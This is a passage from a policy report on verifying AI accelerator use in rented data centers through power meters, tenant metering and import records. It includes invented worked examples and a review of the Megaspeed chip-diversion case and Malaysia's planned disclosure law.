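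*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) tested whether power measurements from a rack of scientific computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory could be used to identify which programs were running. For some programs, precision (the share of identifications that were correct) and recall (the share of actual runs that were identified) were as high as 95%, even with other activity on the rack. The programs were scientific benchmarks that the researchers already knew, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

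Neither experiment covered a building shared by unrelated tenants. Workloads would be harder to detect there, because the main meter records the sum of dozens of independent patterns of power use, and the cooling system responds slowly to all of them. A very large training run might still be visible at the main meter, but a run using 1 of a site's 100 megawatts probably would not be.

The pattern may also disappear for innocent reasons. Sudden swings of many megawatts can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes ways to smooth these swings, including batteries, controls in the accelerators and extra calculations that keep power up during pauses. A company that used these methods to satisfy its utility would also remove much of the pattern an inspector would look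 for, and a company with something to hide could give the same reason for using them.

Scher and Thiergart think that classifying a chip's activity by its power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to cheat, though it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The inspectors could then run known programs on the same machines and record the power patterns, which would give them correctly labeled examples to compare with later readings. In a rented hall, Fenwick could supply the power readings, but the equipment operator or its customer would have to provide access to the code.

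Even if a power trace reliably identified training, it would not show whether the model would rank videos or write text, so it could not always settle legal questions such as whether the US rule's exemption for recommender systems applies. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a company has an obvious use for recommender systems, and it trains them on accelerators too.

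#### Using power to check an account of the work

Baker and colleagues propose a different use for power meters and similar sensors. The equipment operator would first declare what its accelerators did. A small group of physically secured chips would repeat parts of the declared work to check the declaration. Inspectors would then compare the total amount of computing declared with the total estimated from the sensor readings.

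Suppose Bramble's hall uses 5,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, and the jobs that Bramble declares should have used 4,500. The other 500 could run about 400 of its accelerators at full power all month (500,000 kilowatt-hours ÷ 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator ÷ 720 hours). Bramble would then have to show that idle machines, failed jobs or other equipment had used the electricity.

This method does not depend on recognizing a pattern, so smoothing the power would not defeat it. It could also work with existing chips. But Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Researchers would need a reliable way to predict how much power a job should use on a given cluster when it runs efficiently. Otherwise, a tenant could declare an inefficient job and use the excess power for something else. Researchers would also need suitable sensors, tamperproof enclosures and tests to detect declared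 code or data designed to fool the check.

### Metering each tenant

The main objection to site-wide readings is that other work besides AI also uses a lot of power. Scientific simulation, film rendering and cryptocurrency mining can each use megawatts around the clock. If an undeclared AI cluster replaces a cryptocurrency miner, the site's total may barely change. Accelerators can therefore go unnoticed at a shared site even if every reading at the main meter is correct.

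Separate meters for each tenant solve much of this problem, and most operators already have them for billing. The miner's reading would fall to zero, and a new reading would appear under another tenant's name. Housing AI hardware apart from other computers, as proposed, would make the readings even more informative, but an authority could start with tenant meters without any new construction.

The meter readings can also be checked against one another. The tenants' readings, the cooling load and electrical losses should add up to the utility's reading plus any power generated on site. If they didn't, someone would have to look for a broken meter or an unrecorded cable. A landlord that understated one tenant's use to help it would have to hide the missing power elsewhere, for example by overstating cooling. The site's PUE would then look unusually poor.

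Tenant meters measure a neocloud's total load, not the load from each customer. If Bramble rents half its machines to Quillon and half to a bank that models financial risk, Fenwick sees only their combined load. Bramble could meter each rack, but it can also move customers between racks through software, so its job records would be a better source.

Frequent readings can also reveal business secrets to competitors, such as when a new model started training or how busy a service was. An authority could reduce this risk by collecting monthly peaks and totals from everyone and asking for detailed readings only when the other records do not agree.

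### A worked example: 8,000 accelerators and 6 megawatts

In an invented example, Fenwick leases a hall with 18 megawatts of IT load to a second neocloud, Tarn Compute. Sales and import records list 8,000 accelerators as Tarn's, all of one type, each needing 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. After a year, the highest reading on Tarn's meter is 6 megawatts.

The authority compares three figures:

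- The lease allows 18 megawatts, enough for about 13,800 accelerators.
- The trade records imply 8,000 × 1.3 kilowatts, or 10.4 megawatts.
- The meter reading is enough for 6,000 ÷ 1.3, or about 4,600 accelerators at full load.

Tarn may have reserved space for later purchases, which would easily explain the difference between the lease and the trade records. If Tarn had to pay for unused capacity, as operators in Malaysia would, the authority could ask to see the orders that justified the expense. The difference between the trade records and the meter is more important, because it leaves about 3,400 accelerators unexplained.

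| Possible explanation | What inspectors would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Some machines are still in boxes | Boxes in the hall or a warehouse, with matching serial numbers |
| Some are installed but switched off or idle | All 8,000 in racks, and much higher power when Tarn turns them on |
| All are running below full power | All 8,000 in racks, and job records or power limits that explain the low reading |
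| The estimate of 1.3 kilowatts is too high | All 8,000 in racks, and less than 10.4 megawatts even at full load |
| The meter misses part of the supply | Another cable, meter or generator |
| Tarn moved some to another building | Matching serial numbers at the other site |
| Tarn sold some or sent them abroad | Serial numbers missing from every site, with or without sale and export papers |
| The trade records are wrong | No delivery records for the missing machines, or a shorter list from the manufacturer |

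Several of these can be true at once. If each accelerator needed 1.05 kilowatts, as in the H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured, 6 megawatts would power about 5,700. The number left to explain would fall to 2,300.

The authority should first ask Tarn for an explanation, because many of the possible explanations are ordinary. Hardware can go unused for months for lack of cooling equipment or a customer. Indosat's racks reached their site in Jakarta more than a year after the reported date of sale. Tarn's answer would also give inspectors a specific claim to check.

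A single inspection could distinguish between most of the explanations if it combined a count of the accelerators with a power test. Inspectors would record the serial number of every accelerator in Fenwick's hall and compare their list with the manufacturer's. They would visit Tarn's other sites and warehouses on the same day, so that Tarn could not move machines between them to be counted twice. Fenwick would let the inspectors into the building and show them the electrical drawings, and Tarn would open the racks.

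Tarn would then run all the installed accelerators at full power for half an hour, which is long enough for the ordinary billing meter to record at least one complete 15-minute interval. Inspectors would also check whether the hall had any other power supply. If all 8,000 machines were present and the reading rose to about 10 megawatts, Tarn had been using them lightly. If inspectors found 8,000 labels but the reading stayed at 6 megawatts, they would have to open some of the servers, because a label can be on an empty case or a broken machine.

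If they found only 4,600, they would have a list of 3,400 missing serial numbers. Tarn would have to produce a buyer, an export permit or another address for each one. Neither the meter nor the trade records alone could have produced that list, because the meter cannot identify individual machines and the trade records end with Tarn's purchase.

#### High power and no recorded imports

Suppose Tarn's meter peaks at 15 megawatts and the trade records list no accelerators under its name. The hall could be running about 11,500 accelerators at 1.3 kilowatts each, or it could be full of ordinary servers or mining machines.

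Fenwick can narrow this down before anyone visits, because it knows how many racks are in the hall. Ordinary servers at 10 kilowatts per rack would fill 1,500 racks to use 15 megawatts. GB200 systems at 120 kilowatts per rack would fill only 125, and they would need liquid cooling that Fenwick probably helped install. If the hall has 125 racks and liquid cooling, Tarn is almost certainly running accelerators.

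They may still be legal. A finance company or one of Tarn's customers may own them, in which case the import records would list a different name. Tarn may have bought them from a local distributor, moved them from another building, or imported them before the authority began keeping records. They may also have been made domestically. If none of these explanations fits, someone may have smuggled them in or misdeclared them at customs.

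A power test would add little here, since the meter has already shown that the machines work. Inspectors would need the model and serial number of each accelerator, and then the manufacturer's record of its first buyer. They could then follow the invoices from that buyer to Tarn. If the first buyer was in another country and no import record matched the machines, inspectors would first question the last company with an invoice.

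## What the Megaspeed case and Malaysia's disclosure plan show

Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, rented data center space from other companies in Southeast Asia and ran Nvidia accelerators there. US officials suspect it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nobody had publicly found a violation as of mid-November 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2026).

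Three governments, a chip maker, two landlords and several banks have held records on Megaspeed, so the case is an unusual chance to compare their records. It is not evidence of how common diversion is, because investigators picked Megaspeed for its suspicious purchases.

Bridge Data Centres and DayOne operated the facilities Megaspeed used in Malaysia, like Fenwick in the invented example. Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, were the tenants that ran the machines, like Bramble. One large customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

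### What company and sales records showed by mid-2025

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed to 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore unit in Singapore. Singapore company records show that the unit's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, while liabilities reached nearly $3 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. A reader of those accounts could tell that a company with almost no history had acquired very expensive assets with other people's money, but not what the assets were or where they were located.

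Customers seem to have supplied part of the money. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* summarizes a Reuters review of 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. The largest include deals with Apex, such as a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. The approvals also cover equipment orders, data center agreements and loans, so together they touch on most of what a declaration would need. They do not identify the end users of the computing or show any hardware reaching China.

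The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia. Three unnamed people told The New York Times that US officials were worried to learn that the site held Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes, which could easily be shipped elsewhere after the inspection. Boxed servers can equally mean that a hall isn't ready. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof, according to an Arabic account, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

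The account does not name the landlord. Whoever ran the building would normally have logged the visitor's entry, and so may have known of official interest in the tenant a year before the public did.

Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), Megaspeed and the other companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police were investigating whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. In February 2026 they found too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had committed offences over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

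Singapore had records of the transit but needed other parties to tell it what happened before and after. Its home affairs ministry said that Supermicro, the Californian server maker, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the ministry repeatedly asked the United States for help getting the company's information. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the United States had not provided all the information Singapore asked for, according to The Business Times' *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. In March 2025, another minister had said "We have no visibility beyond our borders" about a fraud case over servers last traced to Malaysia, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

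The US investigators did not have a full list of Megaspeed's purchases either. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.

On 24 June 2025, BIS conducted a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, a visit to check that the recipient of exported goods still has them and uses them as declared. Singapore's ministry, which disclosed the date, says it first learned of US interest in the company through this visit. The New York Times reports that US officials raised their concerns with Singapore and Malaysia after the 2024 visit, but does not say how soon after. If the ministry's account is right, the US and Singapore investigated the same buyer for four months without comparing their information.

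Nvidia also made spot checks of Megaspeed's sites in 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Nvidia saw large quantities of servers that autumn in Bridge's buildings, which were Megaspeed's largest site by far. This is the best evidence that much of the hardware had reached a rented hall. But it comes from a seller with an interest in finding nothing wrong, and it covers only the days of the visits.

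### Imports to Indonesia and the unused racks

Megaspeed set up an Indonesian subsidiary in May 2024. Reuters reviewed shipment records from the trade data company ImportGenius, which show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. The records list Giga Computing, part of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, as one supplier.

The deliveries run into 2026, so some hardware seems to have arrived after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list. Nvidia may still have followed the list, since server builders and distributors may have shipped stock they already held, and some of the later deliveries may have been components.

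In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the subsidiary's premises at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked or used, and no accelerators, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). This account of the search comes from one unnamed government official. The police declined to comment or did not reply.

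It is also unclear which premises the police searched. The newspaper describes a search of the subsidiary's office in South Jakarta but also refers to one at an industrial estate 45 kilometers east of the city, where Megaspeed rents space in a data center owned by the company PT HDC. A lack of accelerators would be unremarkable in an office but would need explaining in a rented data hall after two years of imports. HDC's meters could show whether the racks there had ever drawn power.

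Megaspeed was not on the office building's tenant list. A receptionist told reporters that it worked from the office of another data center company, MettaDC, and someone at MettaDC told them about the space at HDC. An inspector who relied on the tenant list would have missed both the office and the space at HDC.

The unnamed official went further, alleging that most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed's companies had probably gone to Indonesia and that much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. The Indonesia claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because Singapore traced servers to Malaysia and Nvidia saw large numbers of them there only months before the search. Comparing serial numbers from the import invoices with those of the machines at HDC and in Malaysia could settle the question, but no published account mentions such a comparison.

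### How two landlords ended their contracts

Bridge acted in February 2026, and DayOne followed nine months later. Both events became public because unnamed people told Bloomberg about messages to lenders.

| | Bridge Data Centres | DayOne |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Megaspeed | Speedmatrix |
| Capacity | 68.4 megawatts | 18 megawatts |
| When it told lenders | February 2026 | From 24 November 2026 |
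| Latest public warning | News reports of the US investigation, from October 2025 | US blacklisting on 23 November 2026 |
| Reason given | None in its memo | None reported |
| Response to reporters | Declined to comment | Did not respond |

Bridge told its lenders in its memo that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, had taken over all the capacity earmarked for Megaspeed. Bridge was starting to seek billions of dollars in new loans at the time, so it had a financial reason to remove a tenant under investigation, whatever it knew about the machines.

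The memo, as reported, was about power capacity. Free Malaysia Today asks what happened to the servers that Nvidia had seen in the building. Zenlayer may have taken them over in place, or Megaspeed may have moved them out. Bridge would know which, because moving that many servers takes weeks and ties up a loading dock, but it had no general duty to tell the Malaysian government.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them items under US export control, and officials will review applications under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department based the decision on the risk of diversion, which is a lower bar than proof that diversion happened. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never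 diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

Published lists of the seven companies differ slightly. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* includes a Malaysian subsidiary called Megaspeed International. The Free Press Journal lists "PT Megaspeed International", with the prefix used by Indonesian companies. The Straits Times is probably right, since officials named only Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. But a landlord in Jakarta that screened its tenants by name could still get the wrong answer, which is another reason to include registration numbers in a declaration.

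The blacklisting did not order anyone to evict a tenant. But BIS warns US companies that any transaction with a listed company is a red flag, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment authority would advise operators not to host, lease to or serve the seven, according to *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*. DayOne also wanted to win back investors after putting a multibillion-dollar US share offering on hold, and had to remove every link to Megaspeed to do so, according to unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. It told its banks that it would end the relationship within 90 days, a period that ends around 22 February 2027.

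Both landlords knew their tenant's name and capacity from the start, and the US investigation was in the news by October 2025. No report suggests that either landlord checked its own meters, logs or cameras for evidence of diversion, or found any there. Both removed their tenant after public accusations. DayOne kept Speedmatrix for more than a year after the first accusation, and for seven months after the press reported Bridge's decision.

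An eviction can also make hardware harder to track. While Speedmatrix is at DayOne, an inspector has an address for its machines. After it leaves, the last good record of them may be DayOne's log of the trucks that took them away. A declaration rule could require the landlord to report the end of the contract and the tenant to report where the machines are going.

#### Comparing the imports with the rented power

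The published figures allow a rough version of the check on Tarn's hall. Bloomberg, as relayed by The Straits Times, reports that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Two simple assumptions about what that money bought give similar results:

- At about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, it would buy 18,400 servers, which are rated at 188 megawatts in total.
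- Megaspeed's internal records include an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.45 million each. If these were 72-chip racks that need about 120 kilowatts, $4.6 billion would buy about 1,330 of them, with a total of 160 megawatts.

Bridge and DayOne together provided 86.4 megawatts. On either assumption, that was enough to run only about half of the hardware at its rated power.

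The gap could have many innocent explanations. Megaspeed rented space in Indonesia and had projects in Thailand, and it may have had other landlords in Malaysia. Part of the money may have bought network equipment and spare parts, and some machines may have been waiting for space in a data hall. The gap is still a reason to ask Megaspeed for the addresses of any other sites. An authority with both figures could have asked in 2025, but customs had the import records and the landlords had the megawatt figures.

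Megaspeed may soon produce a better answer itself, because it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its accelerators. An inventory with serial numbers and addresses would contain much of what a declaration needs, though Megaspeed is paying for it while under investigation. Megaspeed also says US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia have inspected it repeatedly, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, which relays the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics.

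### What lenders began to demand

In 2025, JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed $120.28 million to a $2.8 billion loan for Bridge's Malaysian site. Documents seen by Bloomberg showed that Megaspeed had service contracts there, according to The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China*. By January 2026, at least nine bankers had privately said they were worried about loans that would give Chinese users remote access to advanced chips. One Western bank had already refused to finance a Malaysian data center operator because of a link to China.

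These worries were about US policy in general, but Hindustan Times reports that Megaspeed's removal from Bridge prompted the US banks financing the Malaysian site to tighten their loan documents against possible violations of US law. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026) adds that the new wording covers export controls and the Entity List, appears in a proposed $6.6 billion loan and could let the banks declare a default. These details need better confirmation because the article is a commentary that mostly retells other outlets' reporting.

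Loans for the chips themselves also changed. The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes* cites unnamed people who said that, in the months before the November 2026 US rule, lenders sought large termination fees, higher upfront payments and early repayment when the chips were for Chinese customers. For example, GMI Cloud, a neocloud, wanted a $300 million loan for a data center in Thailand. Under a proposed term, GMI would have to repay the full loan early if the United States put its customer, the Chinese company Tencent, on a list of restricted companies.

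After the rule, some lenders held back Bridge's $6.6 billion loan while they made further checks. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks began reviewing their data center clients, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. The sources here are unnamed too.

The GMI term applies to the neocloud's customer. A landlord with such a term in its own loan would have to ask its tenants about their customers to know whether it was at risk of default. But a term tied to a public list covers only companies already on the list. Neither Apex nor Megaspeed was on it when Megaspeed signed the contracts that Reuters reviewed.

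Strict loan terms also give borrowers a reason not to ask too many questions, and what they report to lenders is private. Bridge's lenders learned in February 2026 that the tenant had changed, but the public found out only in April, through a leak.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Sources disagree about when Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) cites the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, for a date of July 2026. The Vanguard USA relays a Reuters report from November 2026 that Malaysia imposed the controls "last year". July 2025 is more likely, and 2026 is probably a mistake.

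A tenant does not need this permit if it imports servers for a hall in Johor and leaves them there, or if it moves them to another Malaysian building. The permit could therefore document a legal departure from Bridge's site, but it could not establish whether the machines were ever there.

Malaysian officials had trouble documenting even the departure of chips from the country. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported accelerators and later re-exported them. Six days later he said he had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had traded the chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Investigators would search customs records for evidence, starting with the shipping manifests and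 declarations that exporters had filed.

On 12 November, the Malaysian government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit. By 18 November, it was investigating the company, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports.

### The planned declaration

Johari proposes legally requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of accelerators they import. He also wants to know which operators and hyperscale companies are behind each site. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 were operating in November 2026. The government therefore at least has a list of data centers, which no EU country had when the European Commission's consultants asked.

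As the minister describes it, the duty covers the chips that data centers "import". In a rented hall, however, the importer is usually the tenant, its finance company or a distributor, so the duty could miss those chips. If DayOne had to report its own imports, it could truthfully report zero for the hall it rented to Speedmatrix. The law could close this gap by putting the duty on the equipment operator, whoever imported the machines.

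Tom's Hardware pointed out that Johari has also not said whether companies would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit the sites. Without serial numbers, a tenant that had sold 1,000 accelerators could replace them with 1,000 older ones and report the same total.

The duty will apply only to accelerators under US export controls. This limits the burden and fits the plan's purpose, which is to satisfy the US government. It also makes the electricity figures less useful, because a hall with no declared accelerators could draw 10 megawatts if it were full of Chinese ones, and officials would need another source to rule that out. The scope would also change whenever the United States revised its list of controlled chips.

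The Digital Ministry is drafting the law, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves. The US licensing deadline is in February 2027, so operators will probably have to question their tenants for US licensing before Malaysian law compels anyone to answer. Meanwhile, the trade ministry is collecting what customer information it can. In late November, it still had no details from operators about customers based in China.

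On 1 December, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia's customs entries should already name the importers, but the standard tariff codes have no separate category for accelerators. With a list of buyers, customs could search its own records by company.

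The United States may not be able to supply a complete list. License applications under the November 2026 rule will name the recipients of new shipments, but US investigators had to ask Nvidia about Megaspeed's earlier purchases.

Royce Tan, who covers the industry for investors at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, finds the lack of customer data understandable because operators never had to disclose it before and confidentiality agreements bind most of them. He also says colocation operators may have "limited visibility over the ultimate users" of the computing. He offers no data for this, but the published contracts support the claim.

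Tan's immediate priority would be a secure, confidential channel for operators' reports, so that the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. According to The Straits Times, the government wants to record Nvidia's data center customers in a "public registry", which Malaysia would have to reconcile with confidential reporting. If the registry is open to everyone, tenants that insist on secrecy will raise the same objection as hyperscale companies did in Europe. Malaysia could publish the buildings' names and locations, which are hard to hide, and restrict tenants' identities, accelerator counts and meter readings to officials.
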